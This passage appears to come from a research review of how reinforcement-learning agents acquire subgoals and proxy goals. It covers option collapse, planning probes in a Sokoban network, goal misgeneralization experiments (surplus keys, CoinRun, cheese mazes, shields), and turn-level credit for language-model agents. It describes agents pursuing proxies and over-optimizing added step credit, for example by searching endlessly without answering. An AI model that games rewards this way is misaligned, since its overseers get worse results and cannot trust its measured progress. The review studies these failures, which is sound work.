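When both levels are trained together, old experience can mislead the manager because the same subgoal leads to different behaviour as the worker improves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that HIRO deals with this by replacing the subgoal in an old record with one that would make the current worker most likely to take the recorded actions.

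### Why learned options collapse

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, trained an agent without choosing subgoals for it. They set only the number of options. The agent learned each option's policy, when to end it and how to choose among options from the task's reward alone. In a grid of four connected rooms, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing elsewhere. With four or eight options, it was more likely to end an option near a doorway. It also recovered faster than single-level agents when the researchers moved the goal.

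The doorways suggest that outcome reward led the agent to discover sensible subgoals. But Bacon and colleagues found that options tend to get shorter during training. Klissarov and colleagues describe two forms of collapse: either every option lasts a single step, so the agent never commits to anything, or one option runs throughout every episode, so the agent never divides the task.

The way the stopping rule is trained explains the first form. Suppose the agent is following an option for fetching a key, with an estimated value of 0.6. If the option for opening a chest has an estimated value of 0.8, the agent gains 0.2 by stopping and switching. If fetching the key is still the best option, the agent loses nothing by stopping, because it can immediately choose that option again. Stopping is never worse than continuing, so training can raise the probability of stopping but gives no reason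 to lower it.

Liu and Jing (2026) prove a general version of this in *When Do Options Help?*. If the stopping rule and the choice of option use the same value estimates, the rule that maximizes return is equivalent to stopping at every step. If the choice of option also includes exploration, the stopping rule can block that exploration when it ignores it. In the worst case, the resulting losses grow in proportion to the length of training, whereas the losses of an agent that always stops grow only logarithmically.

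They also tested whether option-critic agents improve with more options because each option can last for several steps. In a version of the four rooms where each step gives a reward of -1, going from one option to eight reduced the expected number of steps to the goal from about 963 to 117. When the researchers forced every option to stop after one step, the number still fell to about 123, so the benefit did not depend on keeping to an option.

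Extra options mainly served as backups for one another. In another version of the task, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of states, however many options there were. But the share of states where every option was stuck fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. Liu and Jing trace the problem to settings that made an option's policy commit almost completely to the first action that seemed good. When reward is sparse, that choice is close to arbitrary because it relies on estimates from a critic that has hardly learned anything. The policy then almost never tries the alternatives that could correct it.

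In this case, sparse reward clearly produced something like a habit instead of an intermediate goal, but the problem was easy to fix. In the version with sparse reward, the researchers made 10% of a single option's actions random in the second half of training. When tested without those random actions, the agent needed an expected 55 steps, compared with 307 for an agent trained without them. All 350 training runs improved.

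Designers can make options last longer by adding a term to the task's reward. Bacon and colleagues added a margin of 0.01, so training favours stopping an option only if another is better by more than that. Later researchers justified this margin as a penalty for deliberation. *The Termination Critic* (2019) instead trained options to stop in predictable places, which prevented them from all converging on the same policy.

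Option collapse therefore counts against the idea that outcome reward alone produces lasting commitment to a subgoal. Commitment has no advantage if the agent can reconsider without any drawback, however late the reward comes. Hubinger and colleagues' argument from computation suggests a possible drawback to reconsidering, but it comes from the difficulty of planning, not from the delay.

Delay could still matter once training includes such a margin. Suppose the only reward is 1 at the end, γ is 0.99, and the margin is 0.01. More than about 459 steps before the reward, every option has a value below 0.01, so no option can be better than another by more than the margin. Training would then favour continuing with whatever option the agent had started, even a useless one. Bacon and colleagues did not test this prediction, but it follows from their formula when the value estimates are accurate.

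Collapse also doesn't prove that the agent has no subgoals. An agent that reconsiders its choice at every step, but keeps choosing to fetch the key until it succeeds, behaves just like one that committed to fetching the key at the start.

### Whether the shorter delay explains the benefit

Hierarchical agents have solved tasks on which ordinary agents made almost no progress. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested several explanations for this in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* In their four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to go round a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle out of its way, push a block to a target, or push a block through a maze to a target. The agent's upper level normally set a new subgoal every ten steps.

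Changing this number would normally affect both how the agent learns and how it explores, so they varied the two separately. Learning benefited when each upper-level decision covered more than one step, but longer intervals brought no consistent further benefit. For exploration, keeping the same subgoal for longer seemed to help on three of the four tasks. Even an agent that changed its subgoal at every step could often make some progress, unlike one without a hierarchy.

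An ordinary single-level agent then learned partly from experience that a hierarchical agent had collected. The hierarchical agent supplied 30% of each training batch, and the single-level agent's own attempts supplied the rest. The single-level agent did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the corridor. If the main advantage of hierarchy were easier credit assignment, the single-level agent should still have struggled. It did best when it used n-step updates that added up three steps of reward. The same kind of update made almost no difference to a single-level agent that collected all its own experience.

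In a final test, the researchers replaced the hierarchy with simpler ways to explore. One method trained two single-level agents, one to earn the task's reward and the other to reach randomly selected positions, and switched between them at intervals during each run. Another method switched among five agents that all pursued the task's reward. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks.

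Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from exploration, and that the benefit for learning came from adding up several steps of reward. This weakens the argument that subgoals help by breaking up a long wait for reward. In these tasks, they helped mainly because pursuing them took the robot to useful places. Random destinations worked nearly as well, so the subgoals didn't have to be steps towards the outcome.

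The researchers tested only a few designs, all with a fixed interval between subgoals, and did not vary how late the task's reward arrived. They also note that hierarchy might have other benefits when an agent has to reuse skills on many tasks.

### Subgoals that outlast their usefulness

A lower level that earns reward only for reaching its subgoal has no incentive to abandon it when it no longer helps. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally describes when this happens. If the reward for leaving a subtask is zero, the lower level's task does not depend on how much the upper level values the result.

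Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues (2022), in *Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning*, point out that a subgoal can take a long time to reach, and that random events can make it obsolete in the meantime. Hierarchical methods usually don't check for this until the subgoal's time is up. In their method, the upper level checks constantly and replaces any subgoal that is no longer suitable. This is meant to keep the fast training of a hierarchy while letting the agent react immediately. They tested the method in seven benchmark environments.

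Subgoals can also be impossible from the start. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments* (2023), the upper level often chose unattainable goals early in training. The lower level would probably have pursued each one until it ran out of time, so the researchers ended such attempts after one step.

A worker can waste steps even when its subgoal is reachable. Under HIRO's reward, a worker that reaches its subgoal early does best by staying there until it gets another, much like the agent in the three-state example that stays at the means. With k = 25, however, it wastes fewer than 25 steps before the upper level sets a new subgoal. This limits how much the worker's narrow goal can harm the task, provided that the upper level's next choice is better.

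None of these is a case of goal misgeneralization, because the lower level is doing exactly what its reward specifies.

### Plans inside a Sokoban-playing network

More direct evidence that training can produce intermediate goals comes from a network with no separate upper level. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Each puzzle had four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. A careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable long before the agent runs out of moves. The agent was a recurrent network that performed three rounds of computation before each move. Its designers gave it no subgoals or explicit model of the game.

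The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict specific information from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step there again and from which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and which way. Both did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network had already computed much of this information about its future behaviour.

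Together, the predictions formed routes connecting boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often working on several at once. In some levels, it started with an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first was blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, the extra computation made its plans more accurate.

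To check that the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then altered the agent's internal activity to represent the short route as unused and the first part of the long route as planned. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates on 200 levels of each type, with the range across the network's three layers.

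| What the researchers redirected | Using the trained probes | Using random probes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The agent therefore used these representations to choose its moves. They developed during training at about the same time as its ability to solve more levels when given extra time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a 2025 follow-up, explained much of how a Sokoban network represents its plan and extends it from square to square.

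The planned pushes along the way are intermediate goals. The agent seems to treat them as instrumental, since it drops them when it finds they don't lead to a target, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it values them for their own sake. The experiment also doesn't show whether late consequences caused the planning, because the researchers did not train a comparison agent on puzzles whose consequences came sooner.

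### Subgoals learned by imitation

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) found subgoals in networks that had never received a reward. They trained the networks to predict the next action of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a particular order, either on a grid or as a simulated four-legged robot. The training data contained no labels for the experts' subgoals.

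In the grid task, a linear probe could nevertheless read an expert's current subgoal from the network's activity, and the probe became more accurate as the expert's behaviour provided more evidence. The researchers then learned a small adjustment to the network's activity for each subgoal. They could make the network complete longer sequences in new orders, with a high success rate, by switching on these adjustments in the right order.

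At this stage, the researchers still had to supply the subgoals' names. They then trained a second network, a "metacontroller", to generate adjustments and decide when to switch between them. It learned to switch almost exactly when the expert's subgoal changed, without being given the timing of those changes.

Finally, they used reinforcement learning on the longer sequences, with a single reward for completing the whole sequence. The original network succeeded in only about one attempt in a million. With groups of eight attempts, only about one group in 125,000 would contain a success, and GRPO failed to learn the task. When the metacontroller chose which adjustments to apply, the agent reached a high success rate.

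Part of this improvement came from better exploration, as Nachum and colleagues would predict, but another comparison suggests that the shorter chain of decisions also mattered. A version that had to choose a new adjustment at every step also started with a high success rate, but did not learn the task within a million episodes. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the difference to credit assignment. This suggests that dividing a task can help with credit assignment when the only reward comes at the end, but the evidence is not conclusive, because they also forced this version to switch at every step while training the metacontroller, so its adjustments may have been worse.

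The network had learned these subgoals earlier by imitating agents that already had them, so the late reward did not create them. Keeping that network fixed was essential, because when the researchers trained it together with the metacontroller, the metacontroller usually switched once at the beginning and never again, like an option-critic agent that uses a single option throughout. Language models also learn first by predicting text written by people with goals, so they too could acquire intermediate goals before receiving any reward.

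### Subgoals supplied by designers

The designers of feudal networks and HIRO programmed the lower level's reward for reaching subgoals, so its pursuit of them is not evidence that a late reward would have produced them. Training determined which subgoals the upper level set, but the designers chose what could count as a subgoal. In Nachum and colleagues' experiments, for example, every subgoal was a position relative to the robot. Developers of language-model agents often supply intermediate goals too. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, finds that researchers commonly add feedback on individual steps when final outcomes are uninformative.

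The Sokoban network is better evidence because nobody specified the steps in its plans. Its success is compatible with the collapse of learned options, since the network can revise its plan before every move and so need not commit to any step. Outcome reward can therefore produce subgoals that an agent keeps only while they seem useful. A subgoal lasts longer only if something else sustains it, such as a separate reward, an outdated value estimate or a penalty for reconsidering.

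## Tests that separate the learned goal from the rewarded outcome

While a subgoal stays useful, an agent that pursues it only as a means behaves the same as one that values it for its own sake. To distinguish these cases, researchers train an agent in a setting where two goals earn about the same reward, then test it in one where the goals call for different behaviour. The agent does not learn during the test, so its choices depend on what it learned before.

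An agent that gets low reward in the test may have learned the wrong goal, or it may no longer be competent, so researchers have to check its competence too. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) gives an example of what it calls goal misgeneralization. An agent learned to reach a goal in the top right corner of a grid, with lava always in the same place, and got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. Getting stuck suggests that it had only learned a route, whereas avoiding the lava and walking to the old corner would have suggested that it was pursuing the wrong goal.

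Langosco and colleagues propose a formal version of this check. They compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes in the test. It may be heading for some goal, or it may be a "device", a fixed rule for responding to what it observes. The agent counts as goal-directed if, on average over its paths,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The check compares two probabilities of the agent's path, one averaged over all the goals the researchers consider possible and the other over all the devices they consider possible. If the agent passes this check but earns little reward, its behavior is a case of goal misgeneralization.

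They tried the check on artificial paths in a 20 × 20 grid. It gave a 99.99% probability that the agent was goal-directed when the path led efficiently to the goal's old location, and about 7% when the agent wandered at random until it met a memorised route. But each device chose its next move based on the type of square directly ahead, so passing the check rules out only simple habits.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must be able to achieve the intended goal in the test. Its definition concerns only behaviour, so it does not require the agent to represent a goal internally.

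### Surplus keys

In Keys and Chests, the two goals are collecting keys and opening chests, and only opening chests earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. In a training maze with three keys and six chests, the agent can open only three chests. Each key it misses means one fewer chest it can open, but it can miss a chest without losing reward if another is within reach. The agent can therefore do well by looking for keys and opening whatever chests it comes across.

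In the test mazes, where keys outnumbered chests two to one, half of the keys the agent went out of its way to collect were useless. Its average reward was much lower there than in the training mazes, though surplus keys may not explain the whole difference. The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent is carrying, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the displayed keys.

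Training gave the agent little reason to avoid detours. Its discount factor was 0.999, so 100 extra steps reduced the value of a later chest by only about 10%. The reward was correct, unlike in the theorem of Marklund and colleagues, where the agent stays at the means because it earns reward for being there.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because collecting them is less sparse than opening chests. The difference is small once the agent plays well, since it opens about one chest for every key, but larger early in training, when an agent moving at random picks up more keys than it opens chests. Even then, collecting keys more often could teach the agent to pursue them only if something, such as its value estimates, made keys rewarding during learning. The experiment did not test this explanation.

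### Places and colours as proxies

Langosco and colleagues' other experiments used proxies that are not steps towards the outcome. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward of 10. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

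Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent miss it much less often in the test, and higher percentages helped further. Even an agent trained without displaced coins missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible. The coin may therefore have had a weak influence that the habit of running to the end usually outweighed.

In a similar maze task, the agent had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. It later went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. In another version, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. With a larger region, the agent did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but it still used location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

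One experiment tested whether an agent trained to reach a yellow line had learned a proxy based on appearance. The agent chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this preference but found that changing only the random seed used in training could reverse it. The preference depended on which of the image's red, green and blue channels the agent had learned to use to detect the goal. Several rules fit the training data equally well, so chance can determine which one the agent learns.

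### A policy and a value estimator that disagree

Langosco and colleagues also tested what the CoinRun agent's actor and critic had each learned. They gave the critic 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

The researchers then made the wall at the end permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. But in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through. If the actor had learned to reach the position the critic valued, the agent would have stopped there or come back, so the actor had learned to move right even though the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

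An actor can therefore follow a different rule than the critic that guided its learning. Even if the critic overvalued surplus keys, that alone would not show what the actor was pursuing. Langosco and colleagues did not repeat this comparison of actor and critic in Keys and Chests.

### Redirecting a maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the inner workings of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always within a 5 × 5 region at the top right of the maze. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 test mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner eventually separated.

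A simple statistical model used three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, to predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would go for the cheese. The cheese had a stronger influence when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. The network therefore seems to have learned at least two goals, with its surroundings affecting which one it pursued.

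Mini and colleagues found that the activity of 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the location of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a different maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the point where the routes separated. The move changed in 11% of cases if the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% if it was in a different place. They could also often send the network to a new part of the maze by changing a single activation out of 32,768, although it was harder to send it to places far from the route to the top right corner.

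To influence the network's pursuit of the old location in the top right corner, the researchers recorded how its activity changed when they altered a maze so that the top right path reached higher. Adding this difference to the network's activity in other runs made it more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make it less likely to. Subtracting the difference in activity between mazes with and without cheese weakened the network's pursuit of cheese, but adding that difference had no effect. The researchers had evidently found only part of the mechanism behind each goal.

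### Shields after the monsters are gone

Shah and colleagues tested a case in which the proxy is useful only for part of an episode. Their agent moves around a grid where each apple adds 1 to its reward and each collision with a monster subtracts 1. Shields give no reward, but when a monster hits an agent that has a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best strategy is to collect mostly shields while monsters remain, then mostly apples.

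In one experiment, agents were trained in a grid with apples, shields and monsters, on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, and all were tested for 200 steps. Monsters are nearly always present in the first 25 steps, so the agent with the shortest episodes had little experience of a grid without them. In the test, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone and collected fewer apples than the agent trained on 200 steps. The agent trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200. Once the monsters had gone, both collected shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random.

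This resembles the result with surplus keys, since shields had been useful throughout nearly all of the first agent's training. It is also the closest that any of these experiments came to varying the horizon. But shortening the episodes both limited how far ahead consequences counted and removed nearly all the situations in which shields were useless. Shah and colleagues attribute the result to the lack of those situations. Starting some of the 25-step episodes without monsters would show whether the short horizon also mattered.

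### How many exceptions are enough

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measured how often training has to separate the proxy from the true goal. The researchers trained agents on mixtures of mazes in which either none or between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 separated the two goals. The table shows roughly what share was needed to prevent the failure when the training method drew mazes at random from the mixture.

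| Task | Proxy goal | Separating mazes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Find cheese, usually in a corner | Go to the corner | 10% |
| Find cheese, usually on a dish | Go to the dish | 1% |
| Open chests, usually with few keys | Collect keys | 10% |

In the third task, Keys and Chests, ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and separating mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. Agents trained with few separating mazes still did well in ordinary ones. When they failed in separating mazes, they were competently pursuing the proxy. In Keys and Chests, for example, they carried more keys on average.

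Training can fail to correct an agent that pursues a proxy when few mazes separate the proxy from the rewarded outcome. Suppose the return in each maze lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of training mazes separate the two goals. An agent that always pursues the proxy gets the best possible return in the other mazes, so its average return is at most α below the best. If 1% of the mazes separate the goals, the shortfall is at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best return may, but need not, leave the proxy in place.

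Longer training helped only a little. In the dish task with 0.1% separating mazes, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. With fewer separating mazes, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training still gave worse results than most of the alternative methods did in 200 million. The doubt about Carlsmith's argument is that further training might remove a proxy that reduces reward. These results show that it can, but it may take very long if the agent seldom encounters situations where pursuing the proxy reduces its reward.

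The alternative methods choose mazes according to the agent's regret, which is its shortfall from the best possible return:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π in maze θ, and the maximum is over all policies π′. A program called the adversary selects training mazes by searching for high regret. If the agent ignores cheese that is away from the corner, its regret is high in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary gives it more of those mazes. The researchers prove that if a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its return is within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available mazes.

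In the corner task, every regret-based method prevented the failure when 1% of the mazes were separating mazes. The most powerful version calculated the best possible return exactly and could edit mazes to create more separating ones. It worked well in all three tasks at every share above zero, including 1 in 100,000.

The results were worse when the adversary had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own experience. One such method used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a maze as its estimate. In Keys and Chests, it did worse than ordinary training. The researchers suggest that the agent was unlikely to do well by chance in mazes with few chests, so its highest return there stayed low and the adversary underestimated the agent's regret. Rare success may therefore help a proxy survive after it has formed, because the estimate leaves out returns the agent has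 never achieved.

Selecting mazes by low return alone failed for a different reason. In the corner task, usually about 80% of the mazes the adversary kept were impossible to solve, and agents trained this way did badly even in ordinary mazes. Regret avoids this problem because it is zero when no policy could have done better. But regret-based methods still need training situations that separate the learned goal from the rewarded outcome, or a way to generate them, and a reward that is correct in those situations.

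### What predicts the proxy

The best-supported predictor is how often training separates the proxy from the outcome. Researchers varied this frequency directly in CoinRun and in all three tasks in the table, and more frequent separation led to better results each time. How easy the proxy is to perceive also matters. In the dish task, the agent's input normally had six identical channels showing the dish and one showing the cheese. When the researchers reduced the six to one and changed nothing else, ordinary training was somewhat resistant to the failure even when few mazes separated the dish from the cheese.

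It is hard to predict which features a network will detect easily. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then tested each agent with 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent usually followed colour. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, but shape had the greater influence across many combinations of objects.

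Brown and Young trained 96 agents in two stages, with a different goal in each. Agents often kept some preference for features of the first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents learned less about the second goal's new feature than they would have otherwise. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises these values until the goal is attractive enough.

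Suppose that level is 1, all features are equally easy to learn, and every value starts at zero. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 0.5 each. A red ring is then already worth 0.5, so training on it adds only 0.25 to red and 0.25 to ring. The agent now values crosses at 0.5 and rings at 0.25, although it most recently earned reward for reaching a ring.

A goal learned early in training can thus limit what the agent learns later. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post about the shield experiment and others, conjectures that training favours the simplest goal that fits, such as collecting both shields and apples. A reader replied that the order in which an agent learns things might matter more. Brown and Young's results give this view some support, but a version of their model that left out the order of the two stages predicted the agents' preferences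 almost as well.

Delay concerns how early the proxy comes in an episode, not how early it comes in training. None of these studies varied the time between the proxy and the outcome while holding everything else fixed. They do show that a proxy can form without coming before the outcome. In CoinRun, the agent reached the end of the level and the coin at about the same time. In the task with the yellow line, the color was visible whenever the line was. Keys come before chests, but preventing the failure in Keys and Chests took about the same share of mazes that separated the proxy from the outcome as in the corner task, where the cheese was usually in the corner itself. The tasks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that timing is irrelevant.

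### Whether the proxy is a goal or a habit

Some of these agents may have had habits that only look like goals. *Bad Habits* (2023) shows that an agent that always follows similar paths can learn to rely on coincidences along them, and what it learns may fail once it leaves those paths. *Breaking Habits* (2025) explains that such shortcuts can be a problem even when the environment stays the same. For example, an agent that always passes a lamp before turning left might learn to turn at the lamp, without learning where the turn leads.

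A memorised sequence of moves cannot explain the results in Keys and Chests or the cheese mazes, because each maze had a new layout. A reflex to move towards anything that looks like a key would often leave the agent stuck behind a wall, but the agents found their way around walls. They were therefore pursuing goals, at least in Shah and colleagues' behavioural sense. The experiment on the cheese network adds evidence from inside an agent, because editing the network's representation of the cheese's location changed where the agent went.

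CoinRun is weaker evidence of a learned goal, because an agent that keeps moving right after passing the end of the level does not seem to be trying to bring about any particular state. "Move right" may describe a habit better than a goal. The Keys and Chests agent tried to collect on-screen images of keys it already had, which suggests that its behaviour depended partly on the sight of keys and not only on wanting to possess them.

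Consistent choices are not decisive either. Brown and Young gave each object a score and predicted that an agent would choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

These scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often for about 90% of the pairs left out of their calculation. The agents' choices were therefore consistent, but habits of approaching different objects, some stronger than others, could produce equally consistent choices.

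Surplus keys also don't show whether the agent values keys for their own sake. To test that, the experimenter would have to remove the reason for getting them, as in the devaluation test with animals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They prompted GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, to find its way through a grid, but did not train it on the task. The model fetched the key every time a locked door blocked the way, but in only 17% of runs when they removed the door, so the key was mainly a means to open the door.

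The key still attracted the model somewhat. In the grids without a door, 75% of the moves that did not follow a shortest route went towards the key. Another set of grids had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key. The model may have learned from earlier training that keys are usually worth having, which would explain the attraction without any delay or reward in this task.

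## Language-model agents trained on long tasks

A language-model agent works in turns. On each turn, the model writes some reasoning and takes an action, such as searching the web or running a program, and then reads the result. A long task can take dozens of turns, and in training the agent often receives a single pass-or-fail reward at the end.

In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a typical setup to train agents to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Each question required the agent to find several documents in sequence. The agent could make up to 60 tool calls per attempt and made eight attempts at each question. Apart from a small reward for formatting, it was rewarded only for a correct final answer. GRPO would therefore penalise good searches if the agent misread the last document.

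### Credit for individual turns

Several methods published in 2026 keep the final reward but assign credit to each turn separately. Tao and colleagues measure whether each tool call brought the agent closer to the correct answer, which they know during training. After each call, they give everything the agent has read so far to a frozen copy of the model from before training, and calculate the probability it assigns to the correct answer.

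Let d be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant. A low d means that the text so far makes the answer easy to predict. The basic credit for a tool call is

δ = log(d before the call / d after the call)

A call that halves d earns log 2, or about 0.69. A useless call earns zero, and a misleading one earns a negative reward. If d starts at 4 and is 4, 2, 2 and 1 after four successive calls, the second and fourth calls earn 0.69 each and the others earn nothing. The total, log 4, depends only on the first and last values of d, so the agent cannot increase it by making extra calls.

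This is a potential-based bonus of the kind Ng, Harada and Russell analysed, with γ = 1. Their guarantee does not fully apply, because the potential need not be zero at the end of a run. An agent that gathers the evidence and then answers wrongly keeps the credit for gathering it. Tao and colleagues also average each call's credit with that of the next two calls, weighting later calls less, because a search may find only a link to the document that contains the evidence. If a search leaves d unchanged and opening the document then halves it, the search gets a credit of about 0.23.

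Tan and colleagues use hindsight instead. After a successful attempt, they show the model the outcome and calculate the probability it now gives each action the agent took. An action gets extra credit if this probability is above the average for the attempt. The hindsight formula in the *Survey* compares an action's probability when the outcome is known with its probability when the outcome is unknown. Tan and colleagues replace the second probability with an average over the attempt, so an action that was likely even without knowledge of the outcome can also get extra credit.

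*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the agent identify the important turns itself. When the record of its work gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary that cites the turns containing critical evidence. The method gives extra credit to cited turns in successful attempts, then compares attempts at the same question. It increases a turn's extra credit if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a similar turn, and removes it if any failed attempt cites one. If at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite similar turns, those turns get an extra penalty.

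The table compares each method with GRPO on the final reward alone. The figures are percentages of tasks completed or questions answered correctly.

| Method | Model | Task | GRPO | With turn credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Qwen3-4B | Four search benchmarks (average) | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| TRACE | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Four search benchmarks (average) | 32.5 | 38.1 |
| HCAPO (Tan and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | Household tasks | 77.6 | 91.4 |
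| HCAPO (Tan and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | Online shopping | 66.1 | 73.8 |
| Self-Credit | Qwen3-8B | BrowseComp-Plus | 27.7 | 40.6 |
| Self-Credit | Qwen3-32B | BrowseComp-Plus | 33.3 | 47.0 |

Turn credit does not account for all of these gains. Yin and colleagues' agents could also summarise their work, and agents with summaries but no turn credit scored 32.1% and 36.9%. Adding turn credit raised these scores by about 8.5 and 10 percentage points, on a test of only 83 questions. Tan and colleagues took their GRPO figures from earlier papers instead of running GRPO again. The comparison by Tao and colleagues is better controlled, because both sets of agents had the same starting model, data, tools and final reward.

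Some forms of turn credit also perform worse than using none. GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken in identical situations, reached 90.8% on the household tasks but only 26.1% on BrowseComp-Plus with the 8B model, slightly below GRPO. Perhaps identical situations are too rare in web search for the comparison to be useful.

These results support the claim that a single late reward gives an agent too little information about which steps mattered. Agents trained with TRACE also started making longer series of tool calls earlier in training than agents trained with GRPO. Tao and colleagues suggest that long early attempts usually fail, so outcome reward alone discourages the extra searching that later success depends on. Late reward seems to have made the agents slower to adopt a useful intermediate step, and designers had to supply faster feedback.

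### When the credited step takes over

Giving an agent credit for a step can make it take that step too often. Yin and colleagues found this when they removed the extra penalty for turns cited only in failed attempts. The 8B agent searched excessively and did not learn to commit to an answer. Its accuracy fell from 40.6% to 26.5%, slightly below GRPO's. The 32B agent's accuracy fell to 34.9%.

This resembles Marklund and colleagues' example of an agent that stays at the means. Here, searching is the means and answering is the end. Yin and colleagues think the agent was probably over-optimizing for the extra credit, but they did not test this explanation. The excess searching is also a response to credit that designers added, so it does not show that the late reward produced a goal of searching.

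Tao and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. As they increased the weight on turn credit, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 33.6% to 35.6%, then fell to 31.1% at the highest weight. They suggest that the turn credit had begun to outweigh the reward for a correct answer. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took precautions against this in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*. Before each action, their agent writes a short assessment of its progress. A positive assessment earns a reward of 0.1, a neutral one 0, and a negative one −0.1, while success at the task earns 1. At full weight, an agent that judged 30 steps in a row positively would therefore earn 3 from its assessments, even if it failed.

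To limit this risk, Wang and colleagues vary the weight of the assessments over the 80 training steps. They keep it at zero for the first 40, raise it over the next ten, and reduce it towards zero over the last ten. They say that the internal reward is not potential-based, so keeping it would draw the final policy away from the real task. With Qwen3-4B, the agent completed 96.9% of the household tasks, compared with 91.4% when it wrote assessments but received no reward for them, and 86.7% with ordinary GRPO.

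Phasing out a reward for an intermediate step removes the incentive to keep taking that step. But a habit the agent learned from the reward, such as making unnecessary backups, could persist if it did not make success less likely.

Over-pursuit may also be hard to notice. Chen and colleagues warn that the step-by-step signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may share assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent that gathers evidence endlessly could then score well in both training and evaluation. Yin and colleagues noticed the problem because they also measured whether the final answers were correct.

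### Learning a rare action from rare successes

Turn credit helps little if the agent never tries the right action. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studies how often a model has to succeed with a rare action before outcome reward makes that action common.

In one text game, an agent leaves a room by removing obstacles, such as a locked chest. Each obstacle has a usual tool, such as a key, that works 80% of the time. Sometimes the lock has changed, so the key never works and the agent must use the other tool in the room, such as a hammer. The agent cannot tell from a single failure whether the key jammed or the lock has changed.

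If 5% of locks have changed, the probability that this one has changed after k failures is

π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

This gives a probability of 21% after one failure and 57% after two. If the agent has one try left, the hammer is the better choice once that probability exceeds 44%, so the agent should switch after two failures.

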